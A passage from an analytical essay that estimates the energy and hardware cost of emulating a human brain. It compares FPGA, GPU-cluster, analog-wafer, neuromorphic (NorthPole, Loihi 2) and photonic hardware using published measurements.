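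Al Hafiz and Podobas have since run the full circuit on two FPGA boards, slightly faster than real time, at 73 nanojoules per event. They count only the power used by the boards, not the host server, so a measurement at the wall socket would be higher. They also cite a 2024 result of 21 nanojoules per event on a single newer FPGA.

The analog machine BrainScaleS-1, from Heidelberg University, uses even less energy per event. Each neuron has its own circuit on a 20-centimetre silicon wafer, and its voltages behave as the model neuron's would, so no processor has to calculate them. The wafer runs 10,000 times faster than biological neurons. Schmidt, Grübl and colleagues (2024), in *Demonstrating the Advantages of Analog Wafer-Scale Neuromorphic Hardware*, estimate at most 12 nanojoules per event, assuming that the whole system draws its worst-case power of 2 kilowatts. To fit the cortical model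 on the wafer, they had to shrink it to 7,712 neurons and 2.4 million synapses, less than 1% of the original's synapses.

The 12-nanojoule figure also excludes the energy used to set up each run and read the results. Ten seconds of brain time take a millisecond on the wafer, but about ten seconds with setup and readout included. If the system draws 2 kilowatts throughout, it uses about 120 microjoules per event, more than any result in the table. The machine is far better suited to long runs, and it simulated over a year of brain time in 53 minutes. A client who asks short questions and waits for the answers would get little of this advantage.

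### A circuit with nothing to remember

The benchmark is weak evidence about whether a machine could emulate a person. The model's connections are drawn at random from the average wiring of cortex, so the strength of any one synapse hardly matters. When researchers set every synapse in a group to the group's average strength, the correlations between neurons stayed the same. Senk and colleagues add that a mathematical theory can predict the main statistics of each group's activity without simulating individual neurons.

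Some machines exploit this. In 2022, an IBM system of several hundred FPGAs ran the circuit four times faster than real time without storing the synapses. Whenever it needed a neuron's connections, it recreated them with a random-number generator that started from the same seed and so gave the same connections each time. This removes the need for most of the memory that makes an emulation so expensive.

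An emulation of the engineer couldn't use this trick. The engineer's synapses reflect decades of experience, and no short seed would regenerate them. Learning would also change them during the run, so the machine would have to store the new values. The 35-FPGA system fetches stored synapses from memory, so its 48 nanojoules are a better guide to the energy an emulation would use. But its synapses were fixed too, and plasticity was planned but not yet supported.

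### Eight megawatts for one brain

Suppose each of a human brain's 170 trillion synapses receives one spike a second, and each event takes the FPGAs' 48 nanojoules:

*170 trillion events per second × 48 nanojoules = 8.2 megawatts*

One person-hour would then use about 8,200 kilowatt-hours. At the American industrial price of 9.64 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost $790, about four times the engineer's $200 an hour. The ten-minute answer would use $131 of electricity, while the engineer would charge $33 in total. Running the emulation faster wouldn't change these costs if the energy per event stayed the same.

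The full price would be much higher. Epoch AI's model data centre costs $8.5 million a year per megawatt, so 8.2 megawatts would cost about $7,900 an hour. This is close to the bottom of the LessWrong essay's range of $8,000 to $40,000, even though the benchmark has much simpler neurons and no learning. The agreement is only rough, since FPGA boards may cost more or less per watt than the chips in Epoch AI's model.

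Applying the same calculation to the other results shows how much the progress since 2018 matters. Scaled to a human brain, the 2018 server runs would need 1,000 to 1,700 megawatts, or $95,000 to $163,000 of electricity per person-hour. The consumer GPU would need 12.6 megawatts, or $1,200. At BrainScaleS's 12 nanojoules, the brain would need 2 megawatts, or just under $200, which is about what the engineer costs.

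The FPGAs' eight megawatts is about 400,000 times the brain's 20 watts. The ratio per event is the same if the whole brain's power is divided among its events, which gives 118 femtojoules each. Counting ions at the synapse gives 16 femtojoules instead, and the FPGAs use three million times that. Senk and colleagues put even BrainScaleS five to six orders of magnitude above biology, but their own range for a biological event, 19 to 760 femtojoules, gives a gap of 16,000 to 630,000 times, which is closer to four to six orders of magnitude.

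Very little of the 48 nanojoules per synaptic event can be going into arithmetic. That is enough energy for 2.4 million additions at 20 femtojoules each, and a synaptic event in this model needs only a few. The same energy is enough for about 37 trips to main memory at 1.3 nanojoules each. Updating the neurons uses some of the rest, because the machine updates all 77,169 of them 10,000 times a second, or nearly one update for every synaptic event. The machine also uses energy to carry spikes between boards and to power idle circuits.

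Al Hafiz and Podobas also used their hardware to solve Sudoku puzzles with a smaller network of 3,645 neurons. The board drew only 21 watts, but the energy per event rose to about 110 nanojoules because fewer events shared the fixed power that the board draws even while waiting. The 8-megawatt figure for a brain-sized version therefore looks optimistic, since it assumes one spike a second, whereas neurons in the benchmark fire 3.2 times a second. If the machine's power didn't fall at all when its neurons fired less, the brain-sized version would draw 26 megawatts and use $2,500 of electricity an hour.

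Spreading a network over more hardware also raises its energy use. Half of the cortical circuit used 49 nanojoules per event on one of Al Hafiz and Podobas's boards and 84 on two, and the second board made it only 1.4 times faster. On a conventional supercomputer, going from one node to two raised the energy per event from 275 to 428 nanojoules. A brain has more than half a million times as many synapses as the benchmark, so signals in a simulated brain would have to cross far more boundaries between chips. Newer manufacturing should reduce the energy per event, but nobody has measured it near that scale on hardware as efficient as the FPGAs.

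### Networks the size of a brain

*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022) describes a network with as many neurons as a human brain, which a team at Fudan University in Shanghai ran on a GPU cluster. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports one with twice as many synapses on the Chinese supercomputer LineShine. In *Scalable Construction of Spiking Neural Networks using up to thousands of GPUs* (Golosio, Tiddia and colleagues, 2025), a European team instead kept a record of every synapse in a smaller network on Italy's Leonardo. The fourth large run, on Japan's Fugaku, covers only the cortex of a mouse but uses more realistic neurons.

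| Machine | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Synapses per GPU or node |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fudan's cluster | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 3.4 billion |
| LineShine | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 nodes | 5.4 billion |
| Leonardo | 230 million | 2.6 trillion | 1,024 GPUs | 2.5 billion |
| Fugaku | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 nodes | 180,000 |

The Fudan run needed 65 seconds of computing for each second of brain time when neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 119 seconds when they fired 30 times a second. At the lower rate, simulating one person-hour takes about 910,000 GPU-hours. Even if these GPUs, with only 16 gigabytes of memory each, rented for ten cents an hour, the person-hour would cost $91,000. The engineer's client would pay about $15,000 for the ten-minute answer and wait almost eleven hours for it.

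These measurements are a useful check on the LessWrong essay's price. Each Fudan GPU handled roughly 0.4 to 0.9 billion synaptic events per second of clock time. The consumer GPU in the benchmark handled about 3.5 billion, with the whole network in its own memory. The essay's emulation needs 4 to 5 billion from each H100 just to run in real time, and its neurons are far more detailed. H100s are much faster than the Fudan GPUs, so a single chip may be able to reach that rate, but no run with thousands of chips exchanging spikes has come close to it per chip.

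Golosio and colleagues simulated a model of monkey cortex with 32 visual areas, each on its own GPU. One second of brain time took about 15 seconds, whereas in 2018 a single GPU of the same type took 1.8 seconds to simulate one second of the single cortical circuit. The areas each have about two and a half times as many synapses as that circuit, and the software was different, but these differences probably don't explain the whole slowdown. Golosio and colleagues consider communication between nodes the main bottleneck in large networks of simple neurons.

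### What the human-sized runs leave out

The Fudan team based its network on brain scans of one of the researchers. The scans show how much grey matter each small region contains and roughly how strongly regions connect, but not which neuron connects to which. The team adjusted the model until its simulated blood-oxygen signals followed the researcher's, with an average correlation of 0.93 at rest. It did this on a network of 200 million neurons, then drew the larger network's parameters from the same distributions.

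In a second test, the researcher rated pictures by how pleasant they were. Instead of giving the model the pictures, Lu and colleagues worked out the input to its visual region from scans of the researcher's brain during the task, then let the activity spread. The resulting activity predicted the ratings moderately well, with a correlation of 0.58. To be useful to a client, an emulation would have to see the pictures and form its own opinion.

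The authors list many other simplifications. Neurons in the model have at most about 1,000 inputs on average, though real ones can have 10,000. Spikes arrive without the delays of real axons, and synapses don't learn. According to Golosio and colleagues, the software doesn't store individual synapses either. The time step is 1 millisecond, ten times as long as in the cortical benchmark. SpiNNaker's developers found that simulating the benchmark circuit accurately requires the shorter step. In the Fudan model, the longer step changes neurons' voltages by about 5% within a second, and the errors tend to grow.

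LineShine's network includes delays and has 100 trillion synapses, but the synapses are also fixed. Feng and colleagues left plasticity out because biologists don't yet know enough to set its parameters across a whole brain. They also offer a way to regenerate synapses from seeds, as IBM's system did. In a test on a small part of the network, their method cut memory use to 22%. The full network needs at least 4,608 nodes, which have about 2.7 petabytes of memory between them. That is within the range of the LessWrong essay's estimates, although LineShine's network has fewer synapses and no learning.

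The run sustained 24 quadrillion floating-point operations a second, only about 1% of its nodes' peak. The messages that carry spikes average 357 bytes, but the network links work best with packets of several thousand bytes. The researchers bundled small messages together and used the natural delays between neurons to send them early, which made the whole program 1.6 to 3.6 times as fast as with standard communication software. The main part of the simulation took about 2,900 seconds of computing, but calculating a price per person-hour would also require knowing how much brain time it covered and how much power the machine drew.

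Golosio and colleagues calculate that their software could simulate a network close in size to the human cortex, with 20 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses, on JUPITER, Europe's first exascale supercomputer. Their largest actual simulation, on Leonardo, had about a hundredth as many neurons. For bigger networks, they had four processes each build its share of the connections and measured the memory used, without simulating any activity. An article in Futurism reads as if they had already run the 20-billion-neuron network on JUPITER.

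The mouse simulation shows how much more computing realistic neurons need. Neuroscience News' *Supercomputer Builds Most Detailed Mouse Cortex Simulation* describes a model, built from the Allen Institute's biological data, that researchers hope to use to study seizures and brain diseases. Each Fugaku node held about 60 neurons, while each LineShine node held almost 5 million. Part of the difference comes from LineShine's far more powerful nodes, and the two simulations may have run at different speeds. But the engineer's emulation may need neurons more like the mouse model's, and a human brain has nearly 10,000 times as many neurons as that model.

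### A fly in a virtual body

Computing power is no longer the obstacle to simulating small brains. In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems showed a simulated fruit fly that walks and grooms itself in a virtual world. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, its brain has over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, which the company took from electron-microscope images of a real fly. The cortical benchmark has six times as many synapses, and a single gaming card runs it almost four times faster than real time, so a fly's brain with equally simple neurons should fit easily on one GPU. According to *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), from the technology blog Nexithon Technologies, even a newer map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, with 166,700 neurons, is small enough to run at home.

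People close to Eon Systems had presented its demonstration as an uploaded fly, and other researchers objected. Eon's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) more cautiously describes the fly as "very much a work-in-progress". According to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*, Kenneth Hayworth, who heads the Brain Preservation Foundation and advises Eon, had urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. Carboncopies' *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*, from within the brain-emulation community, warns of "Science by Press Release" and asks for agreed standards of success.

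The main scientific objection is that lifelike movement doesn't show that the brain's wiring produced it. Software for simulating the fly's body already existed, and the essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* points to an earlier video in which that body behaves very similarly without a brain map. *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*, in The Transmitter, reports that University of Washington biologist Bing Wen Brunton's team made the same point by connecting a fly's body to a simulated worm's nervous system and training the combination by trial and error until it walked. A reviewer of the resulting paper, *The digital sphinx*, describes it as a reply to Eon's "grandiose claims".

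The same doubt would apply to an emulated engineer, especially if the builders had trained it to give good answers. The fly also can't form memories, because its synapses don't change. Eon's Michael Andregg says the team couldn't trace the fly's actual motor neurons because nobody had scanned its body, and more computing power wouldn't have supplied those connections.

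## Neuromorphic chips: which brain-like features save energy on silicon

A neuromorphic chip copies only some features of the brain. IBM's NorthPole keeps memory next to arithmetic but doesn't use spikes. Intel's Loihi 2 also keeps memory next to arithmetic, and it computes only when a message arrives. The BrainScaleS wafer replaces digital neurons with analog circuits. The results show which features save energy on silicon, but they don't rank the chips, because their makers tested them on different tasks. Each chip must also store every synapse of the network it runs, and for a brain-sized network, storage matters more than the energy of a spike.

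### Memory beside the arithmetic

NorthPole has 256 cores, each with its own memory and arithmetic circuits. The operator loads a neural network's weights, the trained numbers that act as its synaptic strengths, into these memories once, and after that only inputs and outputs move on or off the chip. The cores have 192 megabytes of memory in total, and together they can read it at 13 terabytes a second, about four times as fast as an H100 reads its main memory.

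On image recognition, NorthPole processed about 1.5 times as many frames per joule as Qualcomm's Cloud AI 100, according to the review *Contemporary implementations of spiking bio-inspired neural networks* (2024). The Cloud AI 100 is a strong baseline because Qualcomm also designed it for neural networks and used a newer manufacturing process (7 nanometres, versus NorthPole's 12).

The chip also runs language models, which read and write text in word fragments called tokens. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a server with 16 NorthPole cards running a model with 3 billion weights. The model uses 4-bit numbers and is almost as accurate as the full-precision original. The server produces 28,356 tokens a second while its cards draw 672 watts, so the cards alone use 24 millijoules per token. A rack of 18 such servers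 draws 30 kilowatts, so if they all run at this speed, the whole rack uses 59 millijoules per token.

The rack runs larger models much less efficiently. It can run three copies of a model with 8 billion weights, each serving 28 users at once and giving every user a token every 2.8 milliseconds. Together the copies produce 30,000 tokens a second, which takes about 1 joule per token at the rack's full power. The model has 2.7 times as many weights as the smaller one but uses 17 times as much energy per token, partly because it needs 84 cards instead of 16. A model with 120 billion weights needs 440 cards, although its weights, at 4 bits each, would fit in the main memory of one H100.

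Keeping memory next to the arithmetic circuits saves energy even without spikes, but it takes a lot of silicon. At 4.7 bits per synapse, the human brain's 170 trillion synapses would fill the memory of about 520,000 NorthPole chips, leaving no room for the extra data that learning requires.

### Working only when a message arrives

Loihi 2 has 120 cores per chip, each with its own memory. Each core can simulate up to 8,192 neurons, and the user writes a small program that determines how they behave. A neuron sends a message only when its output isn't zero, so the neurons it connects to do no work for it the rest of the time. The message can be a number of up to 32 bits, which can carry much more information than a biological spike. All the cores wait for one another at the end of each time step.

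*Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adapts a language model with 370 million weights to this design. Each weight is −1, 0 or +1 times a shared scaling factor, so the chip can add, subtract or skip an input instead of multiplying. About 35% of the weights are zero. The model also keeps a fixed-size summary of the text so far, whereas a standard transformer looks back over all the earlier text for each new token. The researchers, who included Intel staff, put the model's 24 layers on 24 chips and measured its energy use.

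The main comparison is with Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small GPU for battery-powered and embedded devices. There are also results for an H100. The table's energy figures for writing are for 500-token sequences.

| Model and hardware | Tokens written per second | Energy per token written | Energy per token read, 500-token text | Energy per token read, 16,000-token text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted model, Loihi 2 | 41.5 | 405 mJ | 3.7 mJ | 3.7 mJ |
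| Same model, H100 | 13.4 | 10,100 mJ | 6.1 mJ | 0.9 mJ |
| Transformer of the same size, H100 | 22.4 | 5,500 mJ | 11.3 mJ | 3.8 mJ |
| Qwen, 500 million weights, Jetson | 13.4 | 791 mJ | 17.9 mJ | 5.3 mJ |

Loihi 2 generates text with about half the Jetson's energy and a twenty-fifth of the H100's. The comparison with the H100 is weak because the H100 ran far below its memory's limit. It can read the transformer's 740 megabytes of 16-bit weights in a quarter of a millisecond, which would allow about 4,000 tokens a second, but it generated only 22. It was also serving one user at a time, and large GPUs are efficient only when each read of the weights serves many users or many tokens. When the H100 processed a long input text, which supplies many tokens at once, it used a quarter of Loihi 2's energy on the same model.

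The Jetson is a fairer comparison, but it ran a better model. Qwen averaged 51.1% on six multiple-choice tests, while the adapted model averaged 39.6% and guessing would score about 33%. The GPU models also used 16-bit numbers, and lower-precision numbers would probably have reduced their energy use.

Spreading a network over many Loihi 2 chips can waste a lot of energy. Abreu and colleagues estimated 59 millijoules per generated token from tests on one chip, but the 24-chip system used 405 millijoules, nearly seven times as much. Only one layer works at a time during text generation, so 23 of the 24 chips are idle but still draw power. The group expects further optimisation to bring energy use closer to the estimate.

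More zeros might help, because Loihi 2 can skip them wherever they occur, while a GPU works best on regular blocks of data. Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, retrained the same model so that it sets small signals to zero, with cut-offs that it learns for itself. About a fifth of the arithmetic remained. They then projected the speed on Loihi 2:

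*Speed-up = (1 ÷ share of arithmetic left) × (1 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 × share of signals still sent between chips))*

The 0.2 accounts for traffic between chips, which had slowed the original model by about 20%. With a fifth of the arithmetic and 67% of the signals left, the model should run 5.4 times faster. If the chips draw the same power as before, energy use would fall from 405 to 75 millijoules per token. Nobody has yet measured this on the chip. The model's average score on four tests fell from 41.9% to 39.7%. A larger model with 2.7 billion weights lost about as much with fewer zeros.

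Loihi 2 may suit continuous signals better than text. *Accelerating Linear Recurrent Neural Networks for the Edge with Unstructured Sparsity* (2025) reports that the chip removed noise from live audio using at most a third of the Jetson's energy. Sound arrives at a fixed pace, so the GPU has to wait for it and can't save energy by processing many samples together. But the Jetson ran unoptimised 32-bit software, so the true gap may be smaller.

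### Language models with spikes

Other groups have built language models whose neurons send spikes, and most run them on ordinary hardware. *SpikingBrain* (2025) presents two that run on GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX, one with 7 billion weights and one with 76 billion. About 69% of the signals in them are zero. The smaller model starts answering a 4-million-token prompt over 100 times sooner than a conventional model.

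Spikes probably contribute little to that speed-up. The smaller model, like the one on Loihi 2, replaces the transformer's repeated look back over the text with a method whose computation grows only in proportion to the text's length, which saves time on any hardware. *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026), the project's follow-up paper, also reports a more than 40-fold reduction in energy for the smaller model, but this figure is theoretical and uses 16-bit multiplication as the baseline. The reduction would be smaller against a baseline that used 4-bit or 8-bit numbers.

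Zhao, Omidi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models with At Most One Spike per Neuron*, use far fewer spikes by letting each neuron fire at most once per time window. The timing of the spike encodes the value. They scaled this method to 1.5 billion weights. The models matched ordinary ones on language-understanding and common-sense tests but were clearly worse at predicting text, which is how language models write. They estimate energy use by counting spikes, and caution that this does not replace measuring it on neuromorphic hardware.

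### When spikes use more energy than numbers

Counting spikes can give a misleading estimate of energy use because each spike makes the chip look up a weight. Suppose one neuron has to send the number 3 to another. An ordinary network sends it once, looks up the connection's weight and multiplies the two. A spiking network can send three spikes over several time steps. Each spike needs only an addition, which takes less energy than a multiplication, but the chip may have to look up the same weight three times.

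Let T be the number of time steps, s the share of steps in which an input spikes and d the share of the ordinary network's inputs that aren't zero. Spikes then save energy if

*T × s × (weight lookup + addition) < d × (weight lookup + multiplication)*

The evaluation platform *STEP* (2025) assumes 0.9 picojoules for an addition, 4.6 for a multiplication plus an addition, and 3.12 for each bit read from a 16-megabyte cache. Reading an 8-bit weight therefore takes about 25 picojoules, far more than the arithmetic. Suppose a spiking network runs for five time steps, and 20% of inputs are active in the equivalent ordinary network. If we count only arithmetic, the spiking network saves energy when its inputs spike in fewer than about 20% of the steps on average. If we also count reading the weights, the limit falls to 4.6%. It is hard to get below that, because the average is already 4% if each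 active input spikes only once.

In *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (2024), Yan, Bai and colleagues also count the energy for sending messages and for reading and rewriting each neuron's voltage at every step. For a large layer with 4-bit weights, they find a limit of 5.7% at five steps. This limit depends mostly on assumptions about how much energy messages take. Changing those assumptions by half moves it to as low as 3.4% or as high as 10.8%.

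They also paired spiking networks with ordinary networks of the same structure and nearly the same accuracy, measured how active each was, and calculated the energy. In one image classifier, the spiking version used 1% less energy than the ordinary one with three time steps, and 2.2 times as much with seven. A spiking version of Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights, used 3.8 times as much as the ordinary version with 15 steps. Spikes in language models are so frequent that sending a bit at every step takes less energy than sending only the spikes. The spiking network then needs 15 bits to send a number from 0 to 15, while the ordinary one needs four.

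These are calculations for specialised chips, and they leave out the energy of the control circuits, which Yan and colleagues think may favour spikes slightly. *STEP* similarly finds that its spiking transformer uses slightly less energy than a low-precision ordinary one for arithmetic, but more once memory is included. This is partly because the chip has to store the neurons' voltages precisely and update them at every step. The formula in *Sustainable AI* (2025) includes these updates, so it also favours networks with few steps and few spikes.

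Neuromorphic researchers reply that these tests mostly use ordinary networks that have been converted, instead of newly designed ones. In *NeuroAI and Beyond*, Zador, Fellous and colleagues (2026) expect substantial savings where activity is sparse, but think wider use needs algorithms designed from the start to process events. They point to codes that use spike timing and to spikes that carry several bits each.

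Some of Yan and colleagues' own results support this. Spikes save energy in seven of twelve image tests when each active neuron fires only once, but in only one when the number of spikes carries the value. If a chip could send scattered spikes for the same energy per bit as a steady stream of data, spikes would save energy in all twelve. Spikes that carry several bits, which the language model on Loihi 2 already uses, keep the advantage of skipping zeros, but they are not much like the brain's because they are no longer one-bit signals.

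The engineer's emulation can't replace its spikes with numbers, because it has to reproduce the activity of a particular brain. An input fires in only about 0.1% of millisecond steps, so a chip that works only when a spike arrives avoids nearly all the lookups. The case for event-driven hardware is therefore much stronger for emulations than for language models.

### Neurons made of analog circuits

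Each neuron on the BrainScaleS-1 wafer is a circuit with a physical voltage, so the hardware doesn't have to calculate one. Charge builds up in the circuit as spikes arrive and leaks away between them, much as it does across a cell membrane. Only the spikes travel as digital signals.

The wafer used at most 12 nanojoules per synaptic event on the reduced cortical benchmark, a quarter of the best digital result in Schmidt and colleagues' comparison. The wafer uses 180-nanometre technology from 1999, while the digital system's chips use a 28-nanometre process from 2010, so a newer analog chip might widen the gap.

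The wafer is less exact than a digital chip. Its circuits vary, and some can't reproduce the short time constants of the original model's synapses. Average firing rates in each group of neurons were close to those in a software simulation, but Schmidt and colleagues consider it unfeasible to match the behaviour of individual neurons exactly. Matching the averages may be good enough for studying cortex. In an emulation of the engineer, though, the variations would add errors to every neuron, and a second copy on another wafer would have different errors.

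Analog synapses also take up a lot of space because each needs its own circuit, whereas a digital circuit can process many neurons in turn. One wafer holds about 43 million synapses, so a human brain would need about four million wafers. These wafers run 10,000 times faster than the brain, so together they would supply 10,000 person-hours every hour, or one person-hour for every 400 wafer-hours. To benefit from this speed, the operator would need clients for 10,000 hours of one engineer's thought per hour, and connections between wafers that could carry spikes 10,000 times faster than the brain does.

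### Synapses that change on the chip

BrainScaleS-1 can also change the strength of its synapses as it runs. Each synapse circuit records how closely the spikes of the sending and receiving neurons follow one another. The system can use this record for a common learning rule, which strengthens a synapse if the sender tends to fire just before the receiver and weakens it if the order is reversed. Schmidt and colleagues left this plasticity out of their tests, but they expect it to increase the analog system's advantage because a conventional computer has to calculate every change.

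On a digital chip, much of the energy used for learning goes to memory access, because the chip has to read more data for each spike and write the new values back. At the cache energy that *STEP* assumes, looking up an 8-bit strength for each of the brain's 170 trillion synaptic events a second would take about 4 kilowatts. The LessWrong essay allows 32 bytes for a synapse that can learn. Reading and rewriting all 32 at every event would take about 270 kilowatts, if writing uses as much energy as reading. A good design would rewrite only the values that had changed, but the synapse would still need 32 times as much memory as its 8-bit strength alone.

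Synapses in the brain also change at several speeds, and the recording circuit on BrainScaleS-1 covers only part of the range. A chip that ran the engineer's brain using only its own learning rule might form memories during a conversation but fail to keep them properly.

### A human brain on Hala Points

Intel's largest Loihi 2 system, Hala Point, has 1,152 chips and room for up to about a billion neurons and 128 billion synapses. The number needed for a human brain is

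*170 trillion synapses ÷ 128 billion per system = about 1,300 Hala Points*

That is 1.5 million chips. Nearly all of them would be needed to hold synapses, because the brain's 86 billion neurons would fit on fewer than 90 systems.

Abreu and colleagues measured about 17 watts across 24 chips when the model generated output and 25 watts when it processed input, or 0.7 to 1 watt per chip. As a rough estimate, the chips in one Hala Point would then draw 800 to 1,200 watts, and those in 1,300 systems would draw 1.1 to 1.6 megawatts. That is 50,000 to 80,000 times the brain's 20 watts, but well below the 8 megawatts implied by the cortical benchmark's best digital hardware.

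Most of this power would go to nearly idle chips. While the language model generates text, only one chip works at a time, so 0.7 watts is close to what an idle chip draws. Even if spikes took no energy, the machine might still need about a megawatt to keep its chips switched on. Denser memory would save more power than lower-energy spikes, because the machine would need fewer chips.

If the machine ran at life speed, its electricity would cost about $100 to $150 per person-hour at the American industrial price. The engineer charges $200 an hour, so energy alone would no longer rule the emulation out, but the cost of the chips would. To match the engineer's price, the operator could spend only $50 to $100 an hour on hardware. Over five years of continuous use, that comes to $1.40 to $2.80 for each of the 1.5 million chips, with nothing left for circuit boards, buildings or staff.

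The estimate of 1,300 systems is also optimistic. The language model needs 31 chips, including seven for an output layer that Abreu and colleagues had yet to add, so each chip holds about 12 million weights, compared with the 111 million synapses per chip implied by Hala Point's stated capacity. The model may not have filled its chips, but at 12 million synapses per chip, a brain would need about 12,000 Hala Points and nine times the power of the 1,300-system estimate. Leaving room for learning would raise the number further.

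Running the emulation faster would spread the cost of the chips over more person-hours. In the reading test, a time step took about 150 microseconds. At that pace, an emulation with 1-millisecond steps would run more than six times as fast as real time, but one with the cortical benchmark's 0.1-millisecond steps would run slower than real time. A machine with 1.5 million chips would probably be slower in both cases, because every chip has to wait for the slowest one.

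### What denser memory would change

If a Loihi 2 chip cost $100 and lasted five years, running a digital person at life speed would cost about $3,600 an hour in chips and electricity at the chip's stated capacity. To match the engineer's hourly cost, each chip would have to hold about 2 billion synapses for the same price and power. That is 18 times the stated capacity and about 170 times the 12 million weights per chip in the language model.

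Olin-Ammentorp argues that neuromorphic engineers should concentrate on putting dense, inexpensive memory next to the arithmetic, because industry is already making the arithmetic more efficient. Ordinary on-chip memory is unlikely to become dense enough, since its cells have almost stopped shrinking. Olin-Ammentorp notes that even Cerebras's CS-3, whose processor fills a whole wafer, may need external memory for large models. Other designers link many chips together, as IBM does with NorthPole.

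One candidate is the memristor, a device that stores a value as its electrical resistance. In a grid of memristors, the device at each crossing of two wires can hold one synaptic strength, replacing several six-transistor memory cells. When voltages are applied to the rows, the current through each memristor depends on the voltage and the stored value, and the currents in each column add up automatically. The grid therefore stores synaptic strengths and computes with them in the same place, as the brain does.

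The devices in such grids are imperfect, and Yan and colleagues cite simulations of spiking networks that had to include the resulting errors. The sums also come out as analog currents, which a digital chip has to convert into numbers. Olin-Ammentorp suggests avoiding these conversions where possible, but that makes more of the machine analog and therefore less exact, as with BrainScaleS.

Another approach is to stack layers of memory and arithmetic into a block. Heat has limited this so far, but Zador and colleagues think sparse activity could help, because a chip that is mostly idle gives off less heat. In their roadmap, such chips are five to ten years away. They also expect a simplified neuromorphic copy of a mouse brain, with about 70 million neurons, within five years, and a working digital twin of the human brain in about twenty. Hala Point already has room for far more neurons than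 a mouse has, so at that scale, working out the right synapse settings may be harder than building large enough hardware.

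## Photonic hardware: computing and communicating with light

A photonic processor works on the same principle as a memristor grid but uses beams of light instead of electric currents. It can multiply large tables of numbers with very little energy. However, digital chips already need little energy to multiply, and the price of an emulation depends mostly on memory, which is hard to build out of light. The case for photonics is stronger for communication than for computing, because light is much better at carrying signals and the brain spends most of its energy on communication.

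### Multiplying with light

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is multiplying a vector (a list of numbers) by a matrix (a table of weights). In the simplest optical version, each input sets the brightness of a beam, and each weight is the fraction of the beam that a tiny shutter lets through. If a beam of brightness 0.5 meets a shutter that passes 80% of the light, 0.4 comes out. All the beams for one row of the matrix end at the same detector, whose current is the sum of the products. Giving each input its own wavelength keeps the beams from disturbing one another on the way.

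Other chips use a mesh of interferometers. An interferometer splits a beam in two, delays one half slightly and recombines the halves. The delay determines how much light leaves by each of two exits. According to the review *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), the foundational demonstration was a 2017 chip that used such a mesh to recognise spoken vowels.

It is also possible to send the weights as light. *Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication* (2018) proposes letting an input beam and a weight beam meet on detectors. A detector responds to the square of the light's amplitude, so subtracting two readings leaves the product:

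*(a + b)² − (a − b)² = 4ab*

No device has to hold the weight in this design, but a memory has to supply it every time.

The speed of light has little to do with the advantage. McMahon (2023), in *The physics of optical computing*, points out that signals travel at about 0.4 times the speed of light in silicon waveguides and can reach 0.5 in well-designed chip wires. What matters more is that light passes through the processor with almost no loss, so most of the energy goes into turning electronic numbers into light and back. An N × N matrix needs N² multiplications but has only N inputs and N outputs:

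*Energy per multiplication = light + (2 × energy per conversion ÷ N) + (power to hold a weight ÷ uses per second)*

If a conversion takes 10 picojoules, the middle term is about 310 femtojoules for a 64 × 64 matrix and 2 femtojoules for a 10,000 × 10,000 one.

The optical energy needed per multiplication falls as the matrix grows. Photons arrive at random, so a detector that should receive 10,000 of them is typically off by 100, or 1%. A sum needs 10,000 photons for that accuracy whether it has 100 terms or 10,000, so the longer sum uses only one photon per multiplication. *An optical neural network using less than 1 photon per multiplication* (2021) demonstrated this with sums of up to 505,521 terms. McMahon, whose group built the prototype, says its slow inputs and outputs left it many orders of magnitude behind electronic processors overall.

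### The costs that remain

Most photonic systems still rely on electronics for some steps. Ordinary optical materials respond only weakly to the brightness of the light passing through them, so electronics usually performs a network's nonlinear steps, such as applying a neuron's threshold. In *Memory in Integrated Photonic Neural Networks*, Foradori, Auslender and colleagues (2026) therefore expect hybrid machines in which light does the multiplication and carries signals, while electronics handles memory, control and nonlinear steps.

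Holding the weights can also take power. Many chips set a weight by warming a waveguide, and the heater has to stay on for as long as the weight is in use. Phase-change materials keep their setting without power, but writing a new value still takes energy. McMahon thinks it is difficult for any analog computer to exceed about 10 bits of precision, though this would be enough for the roughly 4.7 bits that a synapse seems to store.

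The largest gap in photonic hardware is memory. *A New Kind of Computer*, by the American photonics company Lightmatter, describes a scalable optical-era replacement for DRAM, the main memory of ordinary computers, as an unsolved problem. An optical processor can hold a matrix in its shutters, but a machine with more weights than shutters has to keep the rest in electronic memory and fetch them as a GPU does.

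### Processors built so far

In April 2025, *Nature* published papers on two photonic processors that work inside ordinary computer systems. Lightmatter's has four cores, each multiplying a vector by a 128 × 128 matrix. It does 65.5 trillion operations a second on 78 watts of electricity and 1.6 watts of light. It ran the language model BERT and the image recogniser ResNet without retraining, almost as accurately as 32-bit digital arithmetic. To get that accuracy from analog parts, the designers gave each block of numbers a shared scale factor and amplified weak signals before converting them. They also had to stabilise each of about a million photonic components against changes in temperature.

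The company Lightelligence makes the other processor, PACE, which Hua, Divita and colleagues (2025) describe in *An integrated large-scale photonic accelerator with ultralow latency*. They built it for optimisation problems, not for language. It multiplies vectors of zeros and ones by a 64 × 64 matrix, compares the results with thresholds and feeds them back in until they settle. Dumé (2025), in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*, reports that it solves one standard type of problem in 5 nanoseconds, 500 times faster than the best GPU systems. A successor card, Lightelligence's *PACE 2*, has a 128 × 128 matrix and 8-bit outputs.

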